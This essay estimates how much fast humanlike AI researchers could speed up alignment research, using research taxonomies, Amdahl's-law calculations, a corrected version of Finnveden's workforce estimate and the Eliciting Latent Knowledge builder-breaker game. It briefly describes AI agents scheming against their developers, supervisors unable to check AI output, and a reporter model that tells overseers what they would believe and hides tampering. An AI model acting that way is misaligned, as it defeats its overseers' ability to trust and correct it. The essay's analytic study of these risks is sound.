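# How much fast humanlike AI researchers could speed up alignment research

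## Fast humanlike researchers and the kinds of alignment work

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment concerns what a system aims at, not how capable or moral it is. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that an aligned system may be too weak to carry out a request, and that it may also faithfully run a phishing campaign for a criminal. Much of the work is meant to prepare for systems stronger than today's. *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophes such as mass loss of life or a permanent loss of human control.

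Few people do this work. By Transformer's figures, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about 600 did by 2025. Most of the AI field's resources go to making AI systems more capable rather than better aligned.

A fast humanlike researcher is a hypothetical AI that has about the skills and judgement of a good human researcher but thinks many times faster. The speed-up from a workforce of them is the time a piece of work takes now divided by the time it would take with them. For example, a project that takes a year today and would take a month with them has a speed-up of twelve. The speed-up can be far smaller than the factor by which the researchers think faster, because part of research is waiting.

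### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

"More AI labour" can mean several things, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it excels at tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice, whatever its speed. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom also notes that the outside world would seem very slow to a speed superintelligence. For example, a researcher who thinks 100 times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 100 days to think during a one-day training run.

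A fast humanlike researcher is Bostrom's speed superintelligence with its ability held at the level of a good professional. Its advantage over a crowd is serial speed, the rate at which one mind gets through steps that must be done in order. In the summary's example, someone who runs at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. A long proof depends even more on serial speed, because nobody can begin step nine until step eight has settled what step nine is. By contrast, fifty ordinary researchers can split up fifty variants of an experiment and take one each.

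On this reasoning, a fast mind can match a comparable group at anything by doing each part of the work in turn. The author considers whether groups have an advantage because they bring varied knowledge and approaches, but answers that one fast system could vary its own approach over time. A group of copies of a single AI model would have even less of this advantage, because the copies all start with the same knowledge.

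People disagree about how much adding researchers speeds up science. In the discussion below the summary, one participant reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and attributed the fall to a field's limited attention for new results. A researcher who had worked on graphene replied that the easy experiments run out: after publishing a simple one, he could never do one that simple again in the same area. Both claims are forum comments, and the first relies on data its author had not published. If attention is the limit, AI researchers would help by reading results quickly, but not by writing more of them. If the limit is that easy problems run out, fast AI researchers would face it too.

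### Who could fill the role

Nobody has built a fast humanlike researcher. The closest thing to a sped-up person would be a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats emulation as a fast, easily copied form of human labour, with the advantage that it might have human values by default. He favours cautious work towards it but would not rely on it, partly because he fears it would require holding back other AI development for too long.

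A developer might instead train a system to imitate one excellent researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob. If the system learned from enough of Bob's output to act like him even on questions where nobody could check its answers, that would be a quick route to what Carlsmith, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith considers it wide open whether imitation would get that far. The training data would include Bob's writing but not the thinking that led to it.

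Language-model agents are the existing candidate for fast humanlike researchers. An agent is a model trained on a vast body of text that developers equip with tools for running code and let act over many steps. One that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments on its own is called an automated alignment researcher, or AAR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that such agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes the setup as nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace, and a shared forum for their findings. The experiment therefore tested the effect of several researchers working in parallel at least as much as the effect of one researcher's speed.

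An emulated person would have the same mix of skills as a human, whereas today's AI agents are better at some parts of research than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, and starting the agents from human-written ideas did not improve their results. The comparison was uneven, because each human had only one attempt and at most eight hours. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), where the task was to create new benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), people still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Both findings would make sense if agents are good at improving a score but poor at deciding what is worth measuring.

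Other reports support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use coding agents. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, though that figure measures what researchers chose to delegate, not quite what agents can do. Transformer reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5, a model since superseded, found glaring problems that it had not flagged but identified at once when they asked. A competent humanlike researcher who thought faster would presumably have mentioned them unprompted.

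An agent's success on a task with a score is weak evidence about how a sped-up person would do on a task without one, and an agent's failure to choose a good question is weak evidence that a sped-up person would choose badly.

### What the work waits for, and how people check it

How much fast researchers could speed up a piece of alignment work depends partly on what limits its pace. Thought-bound work is limited by the time that reasoning, reading, writing and coding take, while world-bound work is limited by outside processes, such as a training run, a queue for scarce chips or the wait for a human participant. Compute is the chip time used to train, run and test AI models. Most projects mix the two kinds of work, and the world-bound share grows as thinking gets faster, because a wait too short for a person to notice can take up most of a fast researcher's time.

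The other property is how people can tell whether the result is good. Some tasks have a metric that should rise or fall. In others, an experiment supplies evidence that people must still interpret. A proof is right or wrong, and other mathematicians can usually establish which. Some results can be judged only by argument. A task with a number to improve is called a measurable-goal task, or a number-go-up task. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and experts may disagree about whether someone has done it well.

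Thinking faster shortens work that is limited by thinking time, but it doesn't make fuzzy results any clearer. An output that nobody can judge may be of little use however soon it comes, so work that needs no experiments isn't necessarily the easiest to accelerate.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can check it. "Number-go-up" research has a clear metric, which in alignment might be how often a model tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy). In "normal science," people judge work by its fit with experimental data or by formal methods. He includes mathematics here because the ways of checking it are strong, and most alignment experiments belong here too. In conceptual research, neither data nor formal methods can settle the question, so people must rely on thinking about it. His standard examples are philosophy and futurism.

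The class of a piece of research depends on how its results can be checked, not on the kind of thinking it requires. Einstein's relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense, because physicists could test it using mathematics and its predictions. A topic can also change class. For example, researchers once discussed deceptive behaviour in AI models largely in theory, but they can now test some of those hypotheses on actual models.

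Carlsmith's essay only briefly discusses what alignment work has to wait for, and his remarks point in different directions. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because experiments on AI models run at computer speed, and alignment experiments often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. But if an alignment problem came from pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, researchers would have to vary that stage, and the compute needed would grow quickly. Conceptual work might be easier to automate than experimental work in one respect, because feedback on it need not wait for an experiment.

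In *Three types of automated alignment work* (Forethought, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt instead sorts alignment work by purpose. He defines empirical alignment research as designing and running experiments once people have a notion of what they are aiming for. Conceptual alignment research improves that notion and people's understanding of how to reach and measure the goal. Direct alignment work makes particular AI systems more aligned, for instance by auditing their training data or supervising them during training. He calls empirical work science and direct work engineering.

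Cotton-Barratt's most consequential decision is to classify the design of metrics as conceptual work. In current practice the same people often design a measure and run the experiments that use it, and he grants that the design is often the hardest part. But he separates the two because it is easy to imagine AI automating all of empirical research except the design of metrics. Running alignment experiments takes many of the same skills as capabilities research, so he expects that work to be automated anyway. Conceptual work lacks a verifiable signal of progress, and he expects it to be harder to automate.

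In terms of the two properties, his empirical work is partly world-bound and can be checked with metrics or experiments. His conceptual work is mostly thought-bound and is usually checked by argument. Direct work is a mixture, since researchers of any speed have to wait for a training run, but reading through a lot of training data is pure thought. That reading is easy to divide, so extra researchers would help about as much as faster ones.

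The two schemes classify mathematics differently. Carlsmith counts it as normal science, while Cotton-Barratt counts it as conceptual because he includes theoretical work in that category. Keeping proofs separate is clearer. Theoretical alignment research produces proofs or formal models. Conceptual alignment research addresses what alignment requires and how to reach or measure it, and people judge it mainly by argument. Empirical alignment research gets its results from experiments on models or people.

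### Five pieces of work

The placings below follow from the definitions that the two writers give; neither placed these examples in this form.

| Piece of work | What it waits for | What checks it | Carlsmith's class | Cotton-Barratt's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof about debate | Thought | Proof | Normal science | Conceptual |
| A threat model | Thought | Argument alone | Conceptual | Conceptual |
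| An interpretability study on a small model | Thought, plus short runs | Experiment | Normal science | Empirical |
| A post-training fix on a large model | Training runs and compute | Metric | Number-go-up | Direct, or empirical if the aim is to learn which methods work |
| A trial with human judges | Participants | Experiment | Normal science | Empirical |

Debate is a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. A theorist might prove that honest arguments win under stated assumptions, and the proof would need no computing hardware or human volunteers. Yet Carlsmith lists the original 2018 paper on debate as an example of conceptual research, probably because a proof alone can't establish that the theorem is relevant. Whether real systems and judges satisfy the assumptions is a separate question, and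 it may be the one people care about.

A threat model is an account of how a future system could cause harm. Carlsmith's examples include a 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that training produces a system with its own optimisation process and goals. Writing a threat model is limited almost entirely by thinking, and readers can do little to evaluate one except argue with it.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. A researcher might test whether an internal feature causes a behaviour by altering the feature and checking whether the behaviour changes. This can be quick on a small model. But an AI researcher working at 100 times human speed could do almost 17 hours' worth of human thinking during a ten-minute computation, so a study that seems limited by thinking time to a person could seem limited by waiting for experiments to the AI.

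Post-training is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, chose it as a testbed because public benchmarks already measure many failures, including deception and sycophancy. These benchmarks make results easy to check, but researchers still have to wait for experiments because each attempt on a large model ties up many chips.

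In one kind of trial, human judges might follow a debate between two AI systems while researchers count how often the judges reach the true answer. The judges read and think at human speed. Carlsmith allows for AI judges in experiments like this, so researchers would wait for chips instead of people. The experiment would then measure how well AI judges do, which is only indirect evidence of how well human judges would do.

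### The laboratories' plans

Companies have had plans to hand alignment research to AI since at least July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of compute to multiply its work. OpenAI gave the team four years and 20% of the compute it had secured by then. The team did not last, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic. Transformer reports that he hopes for a model that matches human alignment researchers and that they trust more than themselves to do the work well.

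The ambition has continued after the team ended. In June 2026 OpenAI named building an automated AI researcher as one of its core goals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. By September OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, and it was aiming for the full researcher by March 2028. The company says such a system could also be an alignment researcher, but that nobody can assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities. At Anthropic, Wen and colleagues describe alignment progress as bottlenecked by human researchers, who have more promising directions than they can pursue. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* includes a plan to study automated post-training on production-grade models.

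*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches how a full programme of this sort would run. Copies of one generation of AI agent work with human researchers on aligning the next, and humans delegate a larger share of the work each round. Each round ends with an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming and that each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. Carlsmith's alignment MVP requires less delegation than this may suggest. People could keep reviewing the research and step in only when they saw a problem, so they would stay involved without holding up the work.

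Capabilities research is already getting faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving roughly twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much of the acceleration came from people using AI as a research assistant, with humans still in control. METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

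## Calculations of how much a faster researcher gains

Faster thinking shortens only the thought-bound part of a project. Let p be the share of a project's duration that is thought-bound, and let s be the number of times faster the new researchers think. If the project used to take a year, its waiting still takes 1 − p of a year, while its thinking now takes p/s. So:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

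Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors cannot shorten the part of a program that has to run in order.

The three projects below are inventions, and so are their values of p. Each takes 100 days today, and s is 30.

| Invented project | p | Thinking now | Waiting | Duration at s = 30 | Speed-up | Ceiling at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
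| Theory | 0.95 | 95 days | 5 days | 8.2 days | about 12 | 20 |
| Interpretability on small models | 0.7 | 70 days | 30 days | 32.3 days | about 3.1 | 3.3 |
| A study that trains a large model | 0.3 | 30 days | 70 days | 71 days | about 1.4 | 1.4 |

The maximum speed-up is 1/(1 − p), which a project would reach if thinking took no time. The interpretability project is close to its maximum at s = 30, so doubling s to 60 would raise its speed-up only from 3.1 to 3.2. Halving the waiting instead would raise it to 5.8. Even the theory project would spend most of its remaining 8.2 days waiting, perhaps for a colleague's comments or a numerical check.

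The answer for theory is also the least certain of the three, because when p is high, small errors in it change the speed-up a lot. At s = 30, a p of 0.90 gives a speed-up of 7.7, and a p of 0.99 gives 23. For the large-model study, changing p from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the speed-up only from 1.3 to 1.5. So someone could be confident that theory is "almost all thinking" and still not know whether it would go 8 times faster or 20.

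The formula treats thinking and waiting as separate periods, and it covers one project at a time. Real researchers overlap the two, for example by writing a paper while a model trains. A fast researcher could also work on other projects while waiting, which would increase the number of projects finished in a year without making any single one finish sooner.

### Why the thought-bound share changes

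People plan experiments around their own schedules. Someone who goes home at six may as well start a twelve-hour run, because they wouldn't see the results of a three-hour run until morning either. At s = 30, a researcher could do 360 hours of human-speed thinking during those twelve hours, so a smaller experiment with a rougher answer would often be better.

Suppose that using smaller models in the invented interpretability project would cut the waiting from 30 days to 10, but that the researcher would have to analyse the weaker evidence much more carefully, raising the thinking from 70 days to 105. A person would reject this change because the project would take 115 days instead of 100. A fast researcher would accept it. At s = 30, the thinking would take 3.5 days and the waiting 10, so the project would go 7.4 times faster than it does today, instead of 3.1 times. The formula with a fixed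 p therefore underestimates what fast researchers could do by redesigning their work.

Fast researchers could also stop experiments early. A person often finds out in the morning that a run went wrong in its first ten minutes, whereas a fast researcher could watch it continuously and end it. They could also run variants side by side, which shortens the wait but takes more chips at once. This has a limit, because many computations inside a training run have to wait for earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) calls this limit serial depth in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Extra chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run.

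Some of the time that seems to be spent waiting for an experiment is spent waiting for someone to look at the results. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a common routine in which the company's researchers launch a batch of experiments overnight and review the results in the morning. The company reports that a much faster version of the same model lets them repeat this cycle several times in a working day. The page is a product announcement without measurements, but the example is plausible. If the experiments themselves were short, the overnight wait was not world-bound, and an outsider who timed the project would have set p too low.

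The share can also move the other way, because the queue for chips gets longer if every researcher asks for more experiments. Some questions also can't be studied in small models, because the behaviour of interest appears only in large ones. The large-model study's speed-up of 1.4 may therefore be closer to a real limit than the interpretability project's 3.1.

### Finnveden's calculation

In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how fast such researchers might think and how many of them there might be. He imagined a cautious group of developers some months ahead of its rivals. The group keeps up its pace until a more capable system would pose a serious risk of taking over, then stops and puts everything into alignment research until the lead runs out. He asked how much research the group could do with each month of lead.

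His unit is the token, a chunk of text that a language model reads or writes, often a word or part of a word. The calculation has five steps.

1. *Total output.* Finnveden took this from his companion essay, *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*. Imagine a model that developers train for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. It would have about 11 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Once training ends, the same chips can run copies of it, and together they would write about 20 million tokens a second.
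2. *Serial speed.* He guessed that each copy would write 50 tokens a second. GPT-4 then usually managed 20 or fewer through OpenAI's interface for developers. Larger models would be slower, he reasoned, and better chips and methods would make them faster.
3. *Exchange rate.* He assumed that 100 tokens produce as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work, and that they come from ten copies writing ten tokens each.
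4. *Working time.* A copy that writes 50 tokens a second gets through its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so the team of ten thinks five times faster than a person. People work about eight hours in 24 and chips can work all of them, which triples the gain. Each calendar month therefore holds 15 working months.
5. *Head count.* He concluded that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

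The figure in step 1 is easy to reconstruct. By the usual rule of thumb when Finnveden wrote, a model with 11 trillion parameters should be trained on about 220 trillion tokens, which is about 7 million a second over a year. Writing a token takes roughly a third as much computation as learning from one, so the same chips could write a little over 20 million a second. Finnveden's own calculation uses 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million in the text.

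Finnveden's head count of 15,000 in step 5 seems to be too low by a factor of three. One researcher-equivalent is ten copies at 50 tokens a second each, or 500 in total. Dividing 23 million tokens a second by 500 gives 46,000 researchers, or 40,000 with the rounded figure of 20 million. Only 7.5 million tokens a second are needed for 15,000 researchers, which would leave two-thirds of the chips idle.

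The mistake is in how Finnveden accounts for AI researchers working round the clock. At 23 million tokens a second, the AIs do 230,000 seconds of human research per second. Each AI researcher thinks five times faster than a person, so this is enough for 230,000 / 5 = 46,000 researchers. Finnveden divided by 15 instead, because he included a factor of three for the longer working hours. But working at night doesn't increase the tokens an AI researcher uses per second, so that factor belongs in the working time, not the head count. With his inputs, the result should be 46,000 researchers working for 15 months, or about 690,000 researcher-months, for each month of lead.

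The 600 full-time researchers whom Transformer counted in 2025 would need about 96 years to put in that much time. Finnveden also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute over four months instead of twelve. He estimated that a developer could run about 100 times as many copies of it, or 1.5 million researchers. The same correction raises that figure to about 4.6 million.

The correction matters less than the exchange rate, which Finnveden says he "more-or-less made up". If a second of human research took 1,000 tokens instead of 100, the corrected workforce would shrink to 4,600. He also doubted that any single rate could be right, because AI systems will have a different mix of talents from people and some tasks will be much harder to automate than others. He thought it plausible that a better model would have tasks being automated one at a time, each needing little compute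 from then on.

His other caveats concern the plan around the numbers:

- Human supervisors may be too few or too slow. If AI researchers invented new programming languages and wrote huge programs in them, a person would struggle to judge whether a given line was dangerous.
- A thief who copied the model would wipe out the lead at once.
- Developers may be unable to pay for such a system without selling access to it, which would probably leak information about how they built it.
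- A system may be safe without anyone having enough evidence to rely on it.
- A pause is a very large commitment, and a well-meaning organisation could botch it.

Finnveden's 15 months are months of thinking, and he gives all the chips to thinking and none to experiments, so his result also doesn't translate directly into a research speed-up. With s = 15, the formula gives a speed-up of 8.8 times for the invented theory project, 2.9 times for the interpretability project and 1.4 times for the large-model study. A month of lead would then produce about nine months of progress on the theory project and less than three on the interpretability project, however many researchers there were.

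### Speeds in 2026

The essayist Gwern points out in *LLMs can be faster* that electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons, so AI systems could be much faster than people without being much more intelligent.

The most capable models now write about four to five times as fast as GPT-4 usually did in 2023. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, an independent comparison of models, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 97 tokens a second in its strongest setting, Gemini 4 Carbon at 83 and GPT-6 Astra at 79. These speeds are up to about twice Finnveden's guess. Much faster models exist, but they are weaker. K2 Horizon, at 681 tokens a second, scored 18 on the site's intelligence index, against 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

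Special hardware can reduce that trade-off. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on chips made by Cerebras at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI said this was up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

The table below applies Finnveden's calculation to these speeds, using his 23 million tokens a second and the corrected head count. The last column shows the results if one copy writes all 100 tokens for each second of research in order, instead of ten copies sharing the work as he assumes.

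| Serial speed (tokens a second) | Thinking speed against a person's | Working months per calendar month | Researchers | Working months if one copy writes all 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (Finnveden's guess) | 5 times | 15 | 46,000 | 1.5 |
| 97 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 9.7 times | 29 | about 24,000 | 2.9 |
| 750 (GPT-5.6 Sol, fastest service) | 75 times | 225 | about 3,100 | 22.5 |

At the speed of Claude Opus 5.5, a researcher would fit 29 working months into a calendar month, close to the s = 30 of the invented projects. But that figure depends heavily on the ten-way split. Without it, as the last column shows, the same model would think slightly slower than a person and gain only by never stopping. Finnveden had some reason to assume the split, because a model takes in text all at once instead of word by word. Ten copies could therefore follow ten lines of thought and then read one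 another's results almost immediately. They could divide up much less of the work on a long proof.

Tokens per second is also a crude measure of thinking. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 in its strongest setting takes 644 seconds to begin its answer, which would allow about 60,000 tokens of reasoning at 97 tokens a second. Those tokens could replace a minute or a day of an expert's thought, depending on the question, so the conversion from tokens to human thinking time is still as uncertain as it was in 2023.

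Running researchers faster also means running fewer of them on the same budget. Anthropic sells a "fast mode" that runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, and at its launch in February 2026 it cost six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). At those prices, a laboratory with a fixed budget could run only a fifteenth as many fast researchers at once, and would get a sixth as many tokens in total. Price is only a rough guide to what the computation costs the developer. Paying that much for speed makes sense only if consecutive thought is worth much more than the same amount of thought spread over many researchers.

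### Can more researchers replace faster ones?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its early work on alignment theory, believes that consecutive thought is worth much more. In his toy model, from *A note about differential technological development*, aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, and the other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years of continuous work. If human-level AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, even if the research that brought it forward completes all the five-year pieces.

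Soares was arguing against research that speeds up AI development, but his model can also be used to estimate what fast researchers would add. With Finnveden's 15 working months per calendar month, a five-year piece of research takes four months and a 25-year piece takes 20 months. The whole programme needs 184 researchers, one for each piece, if none of them fails. The other 45,800 or so in the corrected head count would not help it finish sooner. Doubling everyone's serial speed would let it finish ten months earlier.

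This assumes that all 25 years are spent thinking, and Soares suspects that some of them are not. In the worst case, he writes, a field may need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished theory and are young enough to see past it. A sped-up person might not get through that delay any faster. A fresh copy could start from the half-finished theory, but it would have the original's habits of mind.

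He thinks theory is the most serial part of alignment and observing the behaviour of AI models is the most divisible, with much current work in between. Some readers objected that his examples are nearly all mathematical and that engineering divides much better. One cited the speed of technological progress in wartime. A defender replied that engineers can work in parallel once they know what they are building, and that alignment has not reached that stage.

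In a separate post Soares made a stronger claim, that alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled researchers would finish in about a quarter of the time. But he observed that each new person with the vision to lead research goes off in a new direction. For example, alignment theorist Paul Christiano's programme gains nothing from fellow theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Good assistants might double one leader's pace. Soares had tried several ways of getting research leaders to work in the same direction, but all failed. He reasoned that if every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, adding leaders could never bring success sooner than 30 years after the first one started.

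One reader replied that fixed 30-year paths are an odd assumption, because nobody knows in advance how long a line of research will take. If each path instead has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average, then n independent paths are about n times as likely to produce a success in a given year. The average wait for the first success is then 30/n years. Ten leaders who never speak to one another would take three years on average, the same tenfold speedup they would get if their efforts added up perfectly.

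Another reader, who accepted that parallel bets help, noted that Soares is still right if every path needs some minimum time. If each path needs 20 years before it can succeed and then ten more on average, the first success would take an average of 21 years with ten leaders and 20.1 with a hundred. The benefit of adding leaders therefore depends largely on whether a good idea in alignment could succeed in its first year or needs long preparation first, and neither side had data on that. Faster thinking would help in both cases, because it shortens the minimum time as well as the search.

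Others thought that Soares underrated how much researchers working in different directions help one another. Each failed attempt shows newcomers where not to look, so they start closer to a solution. Some readers blamed the community's culture, which rewards new frameworks more than building on old ones, whereas academic journals expect authors to extend earlier work. If they are right, the problem is partly one of incentives, which AI researchers would not have to inherit. Soares's own failures to organise a joint effort are weak evidence, because few good researchers are also good at managing large projects.

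AI researchers would change this dispute because developers can copy them. Soares could not find a second person who shared a leader's vision, but a copy of the leader would share it from the start. A laboratory could put a thousand copies to work on one person's programme, to the extent that the work can be divided. However, the reader's formula depends on the paths being independent, and copies would tend to choose the same path. Trammell considers this a severe limitation of today's models. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to build more varied teams eventually, since an artificial network is easier to alter than a brain.

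Trammell makes a more general argument against measuring research effort by the number of researchers. If two teams do the same work, the second adds almost nothing, because one copy of an idea is as useful as two. Extra researchers help only to the extent that the work can be divided without overlap and the results combined, so there is a limit to how many a field can use at any given time. AI researchers should raise that limit sharply, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. There would still be a limit, though, and he notes that economists' standard models of research don't include one.

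Trammell, writing about technology in general, says researchers have barely studied where the limit lies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and recording the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

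## Is theoretical and conceptual work limited only by thinking?

The invented theory project gained the most from fast researchers because it was 95% thought-bound. Following one real piece of work step by step can help us judge whether theoretical and conceptual alignment research comes close to that. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is a good case because it describes how they do their research as well as what they found. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded.

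### A research game on paper

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system controls the building's machinery. It includes a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to them. But a video can show a safe diamond when the diamond is gone, because some actions replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera. A predictor that gets such a video right must have information about the tampering somewhere inside it. The problem is how to train the system to report that information.

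Christiano and colleagues work on this by playing a game between a "builder", who proposes a way to train the system, and a "breaker", who looks for a situation in which the training would fail. The first round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes adding a "reporter" to the predictor, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow.
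2. The breaker describes a test case. The predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each depends on others. People reason with a different Bayes net of their own.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce. This "direct translator" converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, and the translator would look through those points for the diamond and report whether it is inside the vault.
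4. The breaker describes a reporter that training might produce instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. In this round the builder has no good reply. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the honest one.

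The builder then suggests having a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and afterwards supply the true answers. The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It would catch every trick that a human operator could devise, but it would miss an attack based on physics that people don't know. Next, the builder suggests AI assistants that help people learn the missing physics. The breaker answers that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than doing science, so the assistants might need far more compute than the predictor did to learn the same things.

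Nobody trains a model during the game. The players think and write, and they wait only for each other's next move. The game is largely serial, because the breaker can't attack a strategy before the builder has proposed it. Both features suit fast humanlike researchers. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or get a clear sense of why the problem is hard. At Finnveden's rate of 15 working months per calendar month, a year of thinking would take 24 days.

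### Foresight, ability and time

Christiano and colleagues looked for alignment strategies that work in the worst case, partly because they thought this might be easier than working out what succeeds in practice. They expected to move quickly through simplified examples instead of waiting for experimental results. They also feared that a method that succeeds with human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another.

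In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued more broadly that research on controlling AI depends on thought more than building AI does. He was considering whether it would be good to make people more intelligent. Cleverer people would build advanced AI sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it, but they would also learn faster, so the two effects might cancel out. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect a net gain for control. First, building AI relies heavily on experiments, whereas trial and error can do little for the control problem because nobody can experience an intelligence explosion until it is too late. Progress on control would therefore depend on foresight and reasoning. Second, it takes foresight to see why the problem matters at all, so cleverer societies would be more likely to work on it.

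Only part of this argument carries over to fast humanlike researchers. If control research needs few experiments, then it is limited mostly by thinking, and faster thinking shortens it. But Bostrom was writing about greater ability. He suggested that progress on control may depend on extreme intellectual performance, and that extra time, which fast humanlike researchers provide, might be a poor substitute. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, he saw the same limit in brain emulations, which might be faster and more numerous than humans but not much better in quality. If aligning AI takes an insight that no ordinary good researcher would have, a faster one would run out of ideas sooner without finding it.

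Bostrom was also writing in 2014, before researchers could test hypotheses about deception on language models. Trial and error has been more useful than he expected, at least for today's systems.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, thinks theoretical research could in principle solve a large fraction of alignment without any compute, while purely theoretical capabilities research seems harder to do. His argument does not depend on researchers having exceptional ability. He also thinks safety research is currently shorter of labour than capabilities research. The writer he was answering had some sympathy for this view but pointed out that it contradicts Anthropic's statement that the company needs to build frontier models to do safety research on them.

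Greenblatt's claim is about what theory could eventually achieve, so it could be true even if the necessary theory took fifty years of thought. AI researchers who did 15 working years per calendar year would finish that work in a little over three calendar years. They would still use compute to think, but they would not need any for experiments.

### Facts that theorists may need

Christiano and colleagues can do without experiments because they reject a training strategy if it fails in any logically and physically possible case, however unlikely. In the first round, they do not know whether training would produce the direct translator or the human simulator. Somebody could find out by experiment for an actual model, but they do not need to, because the possibility of the human simulator is enough to defeat the strategy.

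A laboratory deciding whether to release a particular model may care a great deal about those 99. To estimate how likely a failure is, a theorist needs facts about how real models represent the world and which solutions training tends to find. Christiano and colleagues planned to move on to messier systems after solving the simple cases, and thought this would probably involve experiments. Other researchers soon studied the problem in real systems, and *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to language models.

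Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems don't reason with one tidy Bayes net, but they think a realistic system would probably use something similar among its other methods, and that messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier. They also tried other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples. This is a fair defence of their negative results, because there is little reason to trust a strategy with a complicated predictor if it fails with a simple one. Success with a simple predictor would be much weaker evidence about real systems.

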